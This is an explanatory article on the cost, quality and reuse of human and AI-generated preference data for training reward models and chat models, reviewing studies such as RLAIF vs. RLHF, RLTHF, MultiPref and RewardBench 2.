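Meta's reward model for Llama 2 was still improving after more than a million comparisons, which suggests that a large project can keep benefiting from new data. Later results seem to conflict with this, partly because researchers mean different things by "more data".

Hou and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, kept giving a chat model new prompts, more than 200,000 in all. Its results in maths and coding rose quickly and then nearly stopped rising, though the reward model's scores kept climbing. The prompts required no new human judgements, because the reward model did all the scoring. Asghari and colleagues cite the study as evidence that much more preference data brings insignificant gains, but this experiment didn't vary the amount of preference data.

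The reward model itself improved when Hou's group gave it more data. They used 11,000 maths questions with up to 40 solutions each, and tested the reward model by having it pick the best of 64 solutions to new problems. For a dataset of a given size, having more questions helped more than having more solutions per question. The improvement was close to linear as the team increased the share of questions used from an eighth to all of them. The labels recorded whether a solution was correct, so the result may not apply to matters of taste. On a test of general chat, a larger reward model led to worse results than a smaller one, and the researchers suspect that the larger one had learned the noise in the preference data.

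Adding prompts can also make the trained model worse, as happened in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) when the share of newly collected prompts rose from 10 percent to 20 or 50 percent. The paper's explanation is that good prompts are scarce.

In a test on an early version of their collection, Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI added 12 million public comparisons without cleaning them, and their reward model did not improve. It kept improving when they added cleaned comparisons. About 290,000 cleaned comparisons were enough for a reward model with eight billion parameters to beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion.

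The cleaning has two stages. The first, in which AI judges label pairs similar to the ones the reward model gets wrong, ran for eight rounds and produced about a million pairs. Each human-checked pair brings in k similar ones from the unchecked pool:

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5

k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

Here p is the probability the reward model gave to the response that people preferred. A pair the model got wrong adds eight new pairs, while a pair it got right adds four if p was 0.6 and one if p was 0.9.

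The second stage needs no people. If the reward model agrees with a public pair's existing label, the pair stays as it is. If not, the AI judges decide. The team also trained a separate reward model on human-checked pairs alone and used it as another filter. The team recovered some rejected pairs by swapping which response was labeled better, and adding these improved the results again.

In a test of a single round, filtering by AI judges alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human checking raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the AI judges human-labelled examples raised the score by 0.9 points compared with leaving them unaided. The project used roughly 100,000 human labels, about 7 percent of Meta's total, to produce a reward model rather than an assistant.

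### What noisy labels cost

Suppose people slightly prefer shorter summaries, so that the shorter one wins 60 percent of comparisons when annotators make no mistakes. If annotators instead pick the wrong summary a quarter of the time, at random, the shorter one wins only 55 percent. This halves its lead over an even split, from 10 points to 5, so detecting the preference takes about four times as many labels.

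The same reasoning gives a general rule. If each annotator is right with probability p, two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

a = p² + (1 − p)²

This rearranges to 2a − 1 = (2p − 1)². Random mistakes shrink any tendency in the data by a factor of 2p − 1, and the number of labels needed rises with the square of the shrinkage:

labels needed / labels needed without mistakes ≈ 1 / (2p − 1)² = 1 / (2a − 1)

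| Two annotators agree (a) | Each is right (p) | Labels needed, compared with no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 5.0 times |
| 63% | 75% | 3.8 times |
| 72% | 83% | 2.3 times |
| 80% | 89% | 1.7 times |

Raising agreement from 63 to 80 percent would cut the number of labels needed by a factor of 2.3. A group paying $1.30 per comparison could therefore pay up to $3.00 for a more careful one without spending more in total.

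OpenAI's summary data allows a rough check of this model. A single annotator agreed with the researchers 72 percent of the time. If researchers and annotators make mistakes equally often, the majority of three annotators should agree with a researcher 78 percent of the time, and it actually did so 77 percent of the time. The same arithmetic supports OpenAI's practice of buying one label per pair, because three labels on three different pairs are worth about 1.8 times as much as a majority vote of three on one pair, leaving aside the cost of producing the extra pairs.

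The rule assumes that one response in every pair is better, that all annotators are equally reliable, and that their mistakes are independent and equally likely on every pair. It also assumes that the tendencies being learned are weak, like the preference for shorter summaries. For strong tendencies, the rule underestimates how many extra comparisons are needed to make up for noise.

Real annotators break these assumptions. If they all overrate long answers, they will often agree with each other, and the formula will give a reassuring result for biased data. Low agreement, however, can be legitimate. When the Bradley-Terry formula predicts a 73 to 27 split, which a reward model is supposed to learn, two annotators will agree only 61 percent of the time without either making a mistake.

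### Choosing comparisons while the model trains

The largest claimed reduction in human labels comes from Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who tested four ways of training a nine-billion-parameter model. In the conventional version, the starting model writes all the pairs of responses, and the team then trains a reward model and finally the chat model. Another version repeats that cycle after every 25,600 comparisons. The other two update both models after every 64 comparisons, and one of them also selects which responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, that method matched conventional training on 200,000.

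The annotator sees the two responses, out of 16, on which the hundred small networks disagree most. Each of these combines a fixed network of random weights with one that learns, so their predictions differ widely until the data brings them together. Once the reward model has learned from a batch of choices, training changes the chat model's probability of giving each response according to a signal:

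p − ½ + ε

Here p is the reward model's probability that the response beats its rival.

The small positive number ε is one of the paper's main contributions. Without it, a response with p = 0.7 gets a signal of +0.2 and its rival gets −0.2. Models trained this way improved for a while and then collapsed. Nudging every signal slightly upwards prevented the collapse. (A penalty also keeps the chat model close to a running average of its own recent versions.)

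However, no person made any of the choices. Asghari's team used a reward model based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had learned from real human feedback. The model scored both responses, and the team drew the "human" choice at random, using Bradley-Terry probabilities based on those scores. These simulated annotators follow exactly the formula that the algorithm assumes, and they don't get tired or change their standards over time, as people can.

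The team also used the simulator to evaluate the finished models on 1,000 prompts kept out of training, so if the chat model learned to exploit a quirk in the simulator's preferences, that counted as success. The team chose a simulator much larger than the model being trained so that its choices would be complex, like people's. This makes the result more believable, but a trial with paid annotators and separate judges would be much stronger evidence.

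The paper's other headline figure, a 1,000-fold saving, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to the win rates of each method:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n / n₀)^(−b)

Here n is the number of choices, and n₀ and b are constants fitted separately for each method. Extending the curves suggests that a million choices under the new method would match a billion under the old one. A billion choices would average 5,000 for each of the team's 200,000 training prompts.

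Small errors in b make a large difference to an extrapolation that long. The saving grows from tenfold at 20,000 choices to 1,000-fold at a million only if b is about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for the old. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million choices would be about 230-fold.

It is unclear how much of the tenfold saving comes from choosing informative pairs, because the baseline method never collects fresh responses. When Zhang and colleagues compared methods that all collect fresh responses, choosing informative pairs made little difference. Their method, which favours comparisons unlike those already in the data, won 74.1 percent of the time on prompts similar to the training ones, compared with 72.5 percent for plain online DPO. Going from one round to three raised plain DPO's win rate from 62.4 to 72.5 percent, although later rounds also had more data to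 learn from. In this study too, a reward model stood in for both the annotators and the judge. Asghari and colleagues say that earlier work on choosing comparisons reported savings of two to five times, on narrower sets of prompts.

A poor selection rule can also waste labels. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), Li and Yan give an example with one good response and two bad ones. A method that favours uncertain responses may keep comparing the two bad ones because their quality relative to the good one is uncertain, but these comparisons never resolve that uncertainty. They prove that one published method has at least a 16 percent chance of getting stuck like this, for a number of rounds that can grow exponentially. The setting is much simpler than a language model, so the result is best read as a warning about design.

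### Sending people only the doubtful cases

Targeted labelling doesn't need a live system. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft and the University of California, Los Angeles, starts by having GPT-4o label every pair. It then trains a reward model on those labels and sorts the pairs by how strongly its scores support each label.

GPT-4o's labels were usually right when the reward model strongly supported them. When the reward model firmly contradicts a label, the method reverses it. Annotators judge the pairs where the contradiction is slightly weaker. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the AI labels that seem most reliable. The process repeats for about five rounds.

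The paper claims to match fully human labelling with 6 to 7 percent of the human work. On Anthropic's dialogue data, human labels for 6 percent of the pairs raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7 to 89.6 percent. On the Reddit summaries, 7 percent raised it from 78.8 to 88.0. Xu and colleagues then trained chat models on each set of labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare them with the model before preference training:

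| Labels used in training | Wins on dialogue | Wins on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for targeted pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels for every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The 6 to 7 percent claim holds for these two datasets. The targeted version did better than the fully human-labeled one, perhaps because the method filters out confusing pairs. If the experiment used all of Anthropic's comparisons, 6 percent would be about 9,700 human labels, which many funded groups could afford.

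There is reason to expect a smaller saving in a new project. The human labels came from existing datasets, so nobody tested how well annotators handle a workload of mostly hard cases, on which people probably disagree more. If agreement were 63 percent on the targeted pairs and 80 percent elsewhere, the noise formula suggests that the 6 percent would have to rise to about 14 percent.

The accuracies are also surprisingly high. If annotators of summaries are right 83 percent of the time, as the noise calculation suggested, even a perfect reward model would match a single annotator's labels only 83 percent of the time, but Xu's matched 88 percent. Either the annotators were more reliable than that estimate, or the labels in this experiment were cleaner than those a typical project would get.

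The method suits how universities work, because two batches of labels are far easier to arrange than hundreds of small rounds. Xu and colleagues recommend splitting the human labels into only about two batches because smaller batches brought no significant benefit in their early tests.

### What small datasets leave untested

An average win rate is almost useless for detecting rare harms. If one prompt in 1,000 could lead to a dangerous answer, a random sample of 1,000 prompts, the number Asghari's team used, has a 37 percent chance of containing no such prompts. And if a model went from winning half the time to never winning on 2 percent of prompts, its average win rate would fall by only one percentage point.

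Training has the same problem. A random sample of 20,000 prompts would include about 20 dangerous ones, and a sample of 200,000 would include about 200. Asghari's algorithm chooses which responses to compare but takes prompts in random order, so it can't make up for having fewer dangerous prompts in a smaller sample. The team lists prompt selection and longer conversations as future work.

Splitting a dataset across languages has much the same effect. If 20,000 comparisons are spread evenly over 40 languages, each language gets 500. At 63 percent agreement, those 500 are worth about 130 error-free labels. Some of what a model learns in one language will carry over to others, but none of these small-data experiments measured how much.

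Minority preferences are harder still to capture, because a larger dataset can obscure them further. Suppose a fifth of annotators consistently want blunt answers and the rest want gentle ones. Two annotators chosen at random will agree 68 percent of the time, and the noise formula counts the minority's choices as mistakes. A reward model that gives each response a single score will score gentle answers higher, with more confidence as the dataset grows. To serve the minority, a developer would have to record who made each choice and collect enough comparisons from that group. If a minority makes up 5 percent of annotators, a dataset of 20,000 comparisons contains about 1,000 of its choices.

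Cleaning the data could make this worse. Xu's method reverses labels that contradict the dominant pattern, and Liu's discards pairs whose labels conflict with the predictions of a reward model trained on earlier human choices. Both steps remove mistakes but could also remove sincere, unusual preferences. The loss wouldn't show up in benchmark scores if the benchmarks also mostly reflect majority taste.

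Rare failures may take few comparisons to correct once someone has found them. InternLM2's developers used 20 to 100. But to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 prompts, a group would have to test about 30,000 prompts, and someone would have to recognise the failure when it appeared.

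## Whether AI judgements can replace human ones

For summaries and everyday chat, AI judgements can replace most human ones at about a hundredth of the price. They do worse at predicting what a particular person will like, and on questions that have a right answer unless the judge is given that answer. Much of the evidence is also weakened by using one AI judge to label the training data and another to score the trained model, because any bias the two judges share would look like success.

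### How an AI judge labels a pair

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, the AI judges were versions of Google's PaLM 2, and they labelled each pair of Reddit summaries in two steps. The judge first read the instructions, the post and both summaries, and wrote an explanation of which summary was better. The researchers then added that explanation to the prompt, ended it with "Preferred Summary=", and looked up how likely the model was to continue with "1" or "2":

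share for summary 1 = P("1") / (P("1") + P("2"))

If the share is 0.6, the reward model trains on a 60–40 split instead of a single winner.

The order in which an AI judge sees two responses affects which one it prefers. Lee and colleagues showed the judge every pair twice, swapping the order of the summaries the second time. The smallest PaLM 2 model picked the same position both times for 56 percent of pairs, nearly always the second position. The largest did so for 18 percent, nearly always the first. Averaging the two scores for each summary cancels the effect but leaves some pairs with no preference. For example, if a judge gives 0.7 to whichever summary comes first and 0.3 to the other, both summaries average 0.5.

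With these precautions, the largest model matched human choices on 78 percent of summary pairs, and the smallest on 63 percent. These were pairs on which the human annotator had been confident, so the figures would probably be lower if all pairs were included. With the best instructions, agreement was 69 percent on helpful dialogue and 72 percent on harmless dialogue. Adding worked examples to the instructions rarely helped, and including eight cut agreement on summaries from 77 to 70 percent.

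Banerjee and colleagues collected 32 votes on every pair, in random order, and kept the majority's choice. On average, 92 percent of votes agreed with the majority on helpfulness pairs and 88 percent on summary pairs. The labels were therefore stable, though not necessarily correct. When Lee and colleagues averaged over 16 explanations instead of using one, agreement with people fell from 78 percent to between 73 and 76 percent, depending on how much randomness they allowed.

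Taking a majority vote over an AI judge's repeated judgements can strengthen its bias. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) calls a judge biased wherever its probability of preferring a response differs from the human probability. Suppose people prefer response A to response B 60 percent of the time, but the judge prefers A only 40 percent of the time. Voting then makes the wrong label more frequent, because a single vote picks B 60 percent of the time, while a majority of 32 votes picks B about 90 percent of the time, leaving ties aside.

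The votes also account for nearly all of the cost. In Banerjee and colleagues' helpfulness data, writing the conversations cost $16 and judging them cost $1,053. With two votes per pair, one in each order, judging would have cost about $66.

### From Constitutional AI to UltraFeedback

Anthropic started this line of work in 2022 with Constitutional AI. As Lambert describes it, people write a list of principles, such as one asking whether an answer encourages violence. The model revises its own answers to fit the principles and trains on the revisions. A model then compares pairs of answers using a randomly chosen principle, and its choices become preference data. Anthropic combined this data with human comparisons and, as Lee and colleagues point out, did not test one kind against the other.

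Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built *AlpacaFarm* to give researchers a cheap substitute for human annotators when comparing training methods. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with human annotators 65 percent of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other (66 percent). But GPT-4's choices were too consistent, and models trained on them did not get worse when training pushed too hard for high scores, as models trained on human data do. The team therefore built 13 simulated annotators from different models and prompts, and flipped a quarter of their choices at random.

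To check the simulator, Dubois and colleagues also trained models on 10,000 human comparisons and had people evaluate them. The simulator and the people ranked the training methods in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.94 among the methods the team trained itself (1 would be an identical order). A university studying how RLHF works can therefore find out which method is better without buying human data, at least for methods like the ones in this test.

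Lee's experiment, in the same year, tested whether training on AI labels could produce as good a model as training on human labels. Three raters judged each of about 2,000 sets of responses. They preferred the model trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels 50 percent of the time for summaries and 52 percent for helpful dialogue. Correcting for length lowered these figures to 47 and 50 percent. Raters called 88 percent of the AI-label model's answers harmless, compared with 76 percent for the human-label model and 64 percent for the model before preference training.

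The AI labels were less accurate than the human ones. The reward model trained on them predicted new human choices on summaries 74 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the one trained on human labels. On helpful dialogue, the figures were 68 and 76 percent. The finished models were still equally popular, so a less accurate reward model can be good enough. However, all the trained models were the smallest size of PaLM 2, and the tasks were short.

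Lee and colleagues also tried dropping comparisons. The judge scored each new response from 1 to 10 during training, so no separate reward model was needed. When both methods used the same small model as judge, people preferred the summaries from direct scoring to those from the usual method 60 percent of the time.

*UltraFeedback* (2023) provided a downloadable dataset of AI feedback. GPT-4 scored four responses to each prompt together, which helped it apply one standard to all of them. A reward model trained only on this data beat the open reward models of the time by more than 6 percent in accuracy on tests of human preference. It had no such lead over Meta's reward model for Llama 2, which was much larger and not public. Lambert credits the dataset with setting off the wave of research on DPO.

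Published prices of AI feedback, like those of human comparisons, cover different work.

| Source | Judge | Price per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-4 at 2023 prices, both orders, with an explanation | 6 cents |
| Dubois and colleagues | 13 simulated annotators | 0.6 cents |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-3.5, nine responses per prompt | About 0.1 cents |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Qwen-3-32B, 32 votes, including the cost of writing the text | 1.0 cents for helpfulness, 1.9 cents for summaries |

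(Lee's figure is an estimate from OpenAI's price list. The team's actual judge was PaLM 2.)

### What the same money buys

Banerjee and colleagues compared human and AI data at equal budgets, which they believe nobody had done before. They trained three open models, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on helpfulness and on summarisation. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred responses, then applied DPO. They ran every setting twice with different samples.

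To make the AI data, an eight-billion-parameter model took on a random persona and played both sides of a conversation for up to three turns, then wrote two candidates for the final reply. For summaries, it wrote a Reddit-style post and two summaries of it. Qwen-3-32B, a larger model from Alibaba, picked the winner. After filtering, the team had about 105,000 helpfulness pairs and 110,000 summary pairs. Dividing each budget by the price per pair shows how unequal the two sides were:

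| Budget | Human comparisons at $1.30 | AI pairs, helpfulness | AI pairs, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,000 | 21,000 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 52,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

The $1.30 is the team's rough estimate of labour cost.

gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored each trained model by comparing its answers with reference answers on 2,048 test prompts. AI data matched or beat every human dataset at every budget up to $1,000. Most of the benefit came from the first few hundred dollars, and spending more sometimes made results worse. At $1,000, Olmo-3-7B's win rate on helpfulness dropped from 88 to 79 percent, while the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5 to 17.5 percent. Banerjee's group suspects that, because one small model wrote all the text, additional text contained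 little that was new after a while.

By contrast, NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, the best of the human helpfulness datasets, barely changed the models at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000 it overtook the best AI result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. Human data never caught up on summarisation, where $13,000 of it brought Llama's win rate to 59 percent, compared with a best of 72 percent with AI data.

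A small amount of human data made one model worse. Qwen could already summarise fairly well, and it needed about 6,000 human comparisons to get back to where it had started:

| Human comparisons | 0 | 76 | 230 | 769 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 | 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $0 | $100 | $300 | $1,000 | $3,900 | $7,800 | $13,000 | $15,600 |
| Win rate | 41% | 33% | 20% | 28% | 31% | 42% | 52% | 53% |

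Mixing human and AI data did not improve results. AI pairs are so cheap that even a budget with 90 percent spent on human data buys about 14 AI pairs for every human one. The team therefore tested mixtures that spent 95 to 99 percent of a $13,000 budget on human data. For Llama on summaries, every mixture scored between 52 and 56 percent, below human data alone and well below AI data alone. Lee's group had also found no benefit from training on both kinds of label.

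### How far to trust the result

The weakest part of Banerjee's experiment is the scoring. Two of the paper's authors labelled 50 comparisons per task to check the AI judge:

| Who is compared | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| The two authors with each other | 80% | 60% |
| First author with the AI judge | 72% | 78% |
| Second author with the AI judge | 76% | 66% |
| The AI judge with a second AI judge | 84% | 66% |

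With 50 comparisons, each of the human figures has a margin of error of 11 to 14 percentage points. On summaries, the two authors agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance would predict, so their choices provide little basis for assessing the judge. The check also pooled comparisons from different models. A judge could agree with people 75 percent of the time overall and still favour models trained on AI data, and 50 comparisons would be too few to detect that bias.

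The judge's instructions may have favoured models trained on AI data in the summary task. The judge had to check format and conciseness first, and weigh coverage and accuracy only if both summaries passed. Models trained on AI data wrote summaries averaging 92 tokens, while those trained on human data averaged 213. Banerjee and colleagues argue that these shorter answers are evidence against length as the reason for the AI advantage. That argument is reasonable for helpfulness, since AI judges usually favour longer answers, but less so for summaries, where the instructions rewarded brevity.

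The price of human comparisons is uncertain. A different price would change the budget at which human data catches up with AI data, but it would not put human data ahead at small budgets. AI data had most of its effect by $400. For $400 to buy the 10,000 human comparisons in the top tier, each would have to cost 4 cents, less than half the lowest published price. At small budgets, the human datasets had only 76 to 769 examples, which the team considers too few to train on properly.

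A university also doesn't have to pay $1.30 for the human datasets in this study, because anyone can download them. The price matters to a group that needs new comparisons, for example in a language or subject that public data doesn't cover.

The experiment is weaker evidence about judges, because the two datasets differed in more than who did the judging. The human summary data dates from 2020 and contains responses from models of that time, while a much newer model wrote the AI pairs. Every model first learned to imitate the preferred responses, so the newer model's writing could explain part of the AI data's advantage. A cleaner test would have both people and an AI label the same pairs, as Lee's did.

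The models were also small, and the team trained only a small set of added weights in each one. A stronger writer or judge could improve the best results possible with AI data, but larger models might also benefit more from human data. We can't tell from this experiment which effect would be bigger.

### Sending some pairs to people

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, had people and GPT-4 label the same pairs of responses. Its MultiPref dataset contains more than 10,000 pairs with both kinds of label (Miranda, 2024, *Hybrid preferences*). The human labels came from crowdworkers on Prolific, an online platform. Ai2 could therefore build many versions of the dataset that differed only in which pairs used the human label.

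Ai2 used these versions to predict which pairs were worth sending to people:

1. It trained reward models on different versions and scored each on RewardBench.
2. It described each version by counting the human-labelled pairs with certain features, such as a long prompt or two similar responses.
3. It fitted a quadratic formula that predicts the RewardBench score from those counts.
4. It used the formula to score many new combinations without training on them, and kept the one with the highest prediction.

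The best combination used human labels for about 37 percent of the pairs and AI labels for the rest, and it beat using human labels for all of them. At $1.30 for a human label and one cent for an AI label, labelling 10,000 pairs this way would cost about $4,900 instead of $13,000. Ai2 found similar patterns in three other datasets, including HelpSteer2 and AlpacaFarm's.

Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderately complicated requests. Miranda suggests that an AI judge can handle simple prompts, while the most complicated may be as hard for crowdworkers as for the judge. If so, a group should not send its hardest pairs to crowdworkers by default, and might need experts, who charge much more.

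This result doesn't contradict Banerjee's finding about mixtures. Banerjee's group combined two datasets with different prompts and responses and chose the proportions by cost, while Ai2 kept the pairs the same and chose who should label each one. Targeted human labels also beat randomly placed ones in Xu's experiments, which used far fewer human labels. But Ai2 measured success by a reward-model benchmark, so the 37 percent figure shows how to get a better reward model, and people might not notice any difference in the chat model trained with it.

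### What happens when people score the results

The clearest warning comes from a Tencent study. Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rank nine responses to each of 18,500 prompts and used the rankings to train a 13-billion-parameter model. About 20 annotators, who didn't know which model wrote which answer, then compared the models on 240 new prompts. They also marked whether each answer was satisfactory on its own, meaning honest, harmless and helpful.

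| Model | Satisfactory answers | Preference win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 62.9% | 50% |
| Trained on AI labels | 58.3% | 58.1% |
| Trained on AI labels with answer checking | 65.0% | 56.9% |

People preferred the AI-trained model's answers, although fewer of them were satisfactory. The model had learned a more detailed and attractive style. When its answer was already right, as in a calculation of the tip for a haircut, people preferred it for the extra explanation. In other cases the extra detail was wrong. For example, when asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem, the model added a commentary that misdescribed the poem.

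The cause was GPT-3.5's poor labelling of questions with a right answer. It agreed with human checkers on 78 percent of open questions but only 56 percent of maths problems and 48 percent of multiple-choice questions, slightly worse than tossing a coin. Li and colleagues fixed much of this by giving the judge the correct answers and having it check each response against them before looking at the reasoning. Accuracy rose to 80 percent on maths and 82 percent on multiple choice, while the cost per prompt rose from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35.

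In a test of 240 prompts, the number of satisfactory answers fell by 11, and the improvement over the starting model was 5 answers, so the improvement could be chance. The fall is more believable because exam results also fell. After 360 training steps, the average score on four benchmarks had dropped from 47.3 to 39.4 with plain AI labels but stayed at 47.3 with answer checking. GPT-3.5 was a much weaker judge than the models available now, so its error rates are out of date. But Banerjee's experiment measured only win rates, which can still rise while answers get less accurate.

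Three studies from 2026 add smaller human checks. One of them, *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), asked four annotators to judge 100 grammar-correction pairs that had each received three AI votes. Where the annotators reached a consensus, the AI judgement matched it 77 percent of the time when the votes were unanimous and 58 percent when they were split. The samples are small, but they suggest that split votes could be a cheap way to find doubtful labels, which a group could drop or send to people.

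*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) tested labels from a probe, a very small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. People compared models trained on the probe's labels with models trained on 50,000 original labels from Anthropic's dialogue data. The probe's labels did better with IPO, a relative of DPO, and worse with DPO. An AI judge favoured the same side as people in all six comparisons. This agreement gives some support to experiments scored only by AI judges, though the human evaluation was small.

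Predicting one person's choices is harder than predicting the majority's. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a model used some of a buyer's past choices between two options to predict the rest. It was right 61.6 percent of the time, and better than chance for 79 percent of buyers. The paper describes this as useful for early checks but too unreliable to replace human evaluation. AI labels may therefore be better suited to training a general assistant than to studying how people's preferences differ.

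Lee trained one model on human labels and another on AI labels for the same pairs, then had people choose between the models' outputs. None of these three studies repeats that experiment with current models. A university could do so. At $1.30 a judgement, 2,000 final comparisons with three raters each would cost $7,800.

### Objections, and which ones open weights remove

Some of the problems with AI feedback arise because the judge runs on a company's servers. An open-weight judge, whose developer publishes the weights so that anyone can run it, avoids those problems but not the others.

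Using judges from different developers to label the data and score the model reduces shared bias somewhat. Banerjee's group did this with one judge from Alibaba and one from OpenAI. But developers train their models on much of the same text, and many use other models' output. Open weights do not remove this bias, but they make it easier to study because researchers can run the same judge thousands of times and change one feature of a response at a time. Lee and colleagues warn that training could amplify a judge's biases, and they would keep trained human experts as the standard in medicine, law and employment.

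Lambert cites research showing that language models prefer their own responses to those of other models. This bias could have affected Tencent's labels, because GPT-3.5 was judging sets that included answers from ChatGPT. It is less of a problem when one model writes both responses and a different model judges them, as in Banerjee's data. A group can arrange this with any judge, though open weights give it more judges to choose from. The bias can return at the scoring stage if a trained model has learned to write like the judge.

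**Dependence on a company's earlier human data.** A judge may be good at predicting human choices because its developer paid for human comparisons. A university using it would then depend on the company's data, and would fall behind wherever that data was sparse or out of date. Lee's result partly answers this objection. The PaLM 2 judges had been trained to follow instructions but had had no reinforcement learning, and the largest still matched people on 78 percent of the summary pairs, so a judge can be useful without RLHF, at least for summaries. Most of the objection still applies to models with open weights, because a developer can publish the weights and keep the training data secret. Outsiders could see what human data a model's judgements rest on only if the model were fully open.

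A company can change or withdraw a model while a study is under way. Lee and colleagues note that their results may not be exactly reproducible, because the PaLM 2 models on Google's cloud service may change. Open weights remove this problem. The price list that Banerjee's group used no longer includes the group's models, but other researchers can still run the same judge on their own computers.

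**Licence terms.** Companies that sell access to their models commonly forbid customers to use the output to build competing models, so releasing a model trained on that output is risky. An open-weight judge with a permissive licence avoids this problem. Qwen-3-32B and gpt-oss-20b both use Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. The model that wrote Banerjee's conversations uses Meta's Llama licence, which has more conditions. Other parts of the pipeline can also add restrictions. Banerjee and colleagues plan to release their AI-made datasets for non-commercial research only, because the persona collection they used to start the conversations has that restriction.

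## Whether preference data can be shared and reused

If ten universities each bought 10,000 comparisons and shared them, each would have 100,000. Sharing only helps if comparisons collected for one model are useful for training another. Old comparisons can still train reward models and help pick the best of several answers, but they are probably less useful for improving a newer chat model. Some large public datasets are also low quality.

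### Why comparisons age

A comparison records a choice between two particular responses. Suppose an early chat model often rambles, so annotators mostly choose the shorter answer and the reward model learns to give rambling answers low scores. A later model stays on topic but sometimes invents a reference. The old comparisons contain few examples of that mistake, so the reward model may give a high score to an answer with an invented reference because it is short and clear.

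DPO has a similar weakness. If the new model would almost never write either response in an old comparison, changing the probabilities of those responses has little direct effect on what it does write. The comparison can then help only if the model learns something more general from it, such as to show its working.

The questions people ask also change over time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Russian prompts rose from 1 percent of the total in April 2023 to 15.7 percent in December 2024. A reward model trained only on the earlier votes would have had very little Russian in its training data.

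How much on-policy data matters is less certain than industry practice suggests. In his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls the need for it "not well documented". He cites the repeated rounds of data collection behind early versions of Claude and Llama 2, and one experiment, which tested something slightly different from the effect of the comparisons' age.

### What the on-policy experiment found

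That experiment comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a harder version of the RewardBench test. For most questions, a reward model has to pick the one good response out of four. To find out whether a high score on the test leads to a better chat model, the team trained the same chat model using PPO with each of 17 reward models. The starting model was an eight-billion-parameter version of Ai2's Tülu 3 that had only learned to imitate written answers, and it averaged 54.1 across nine skill tests.

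The table leaves out three reward models that the team deliberately made bad by reversing labels. The last column shows a simpler use of a reward model, in which the chat model writes 16 answers and the reward model picks one. That column uses a different set of tests, so its numbers aren't comparable with those in the PPO column.

| Reward model started from | Comparisons it learned from | RewardBench 2 score | Chat model after PPO | Best of 16 answers |
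|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (nine reward models) | Tülu's, some with Skywork's added | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Tülu 3 (two) | Skywork's only | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct (three) | Tülu's, some with Skywork's added | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

The reward models built from Llama had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at picking answers. In PPO, however, they improved the chat model by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, compared with 5.4 to 6.6 points for the nine in the first row. One of the Llama-based reward models was trained on the same Tülu comparisons as six of those nine, and the chat model still reached only 56.4, so the problem there was using a reward model built from a different starting model, not the comparisons.

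Sharing comparisons is therefore safer for a university than sharing a finished reward model. Malik and colleagues advise copying the method behind a good reward model instead of downloading the model. A group could also skip the reward model. DPO on the Tülu comparisons brought the same chat model to 60.3, about as high as the best PPO runs.

The Skywork row is more relevant to reusing data. Skywork's 80,000 comparisons came from existing public datasets, and reward models trained only on them improved the chat model by 2.9 to 4.4 points. Malik and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to prompts that differed from the ones used in PPO. But the Tülu data also included responses written by the model in training, so the experiment can't separate the effect of unfamiliar prompts from that of unfamiliar responses. It also rests on two reward models, and GPT-4o made the judgements in the Tülu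 data. The result suggests that reused comparisons lose part of their value, perhaps a third to a half in this case, but it is weak evidence for a general rule.

### What old comparisons are still good for

Pooling datasets improved the reward models themselves. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored 63.7 on the benchmark when trained on Tülu's comparisons, 64.5 when trained on Skywork's and 73.3 when trained on both. The combination also scored highest with every other starting model on which Malik and colleagues tried all three options. Adding Skywork's data did no visible harm in PPO.

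A group can use a reward model trained on old data to choose the best of several answers from its chat model, then train the chat model to imitate the chosen answers. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models at picking answers and found a correlation of 0.87 between the results and the models' benchmark scores. This method pushes the chat model less strongly towards answers the reward model overrates, since the reward model can only choose among answers the chat model already writes.

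Prompts can remain useful after the responses to them are outdated. A group could take 20,000 human-written prompts from an old dataset, have its own model write two new responses to each, and use an AI judge to compare them. At the roughly one cent per pair that Banerjee's team paid, the comparisons would cost about $200. The new data would be on-policy but would no longer include human choices.

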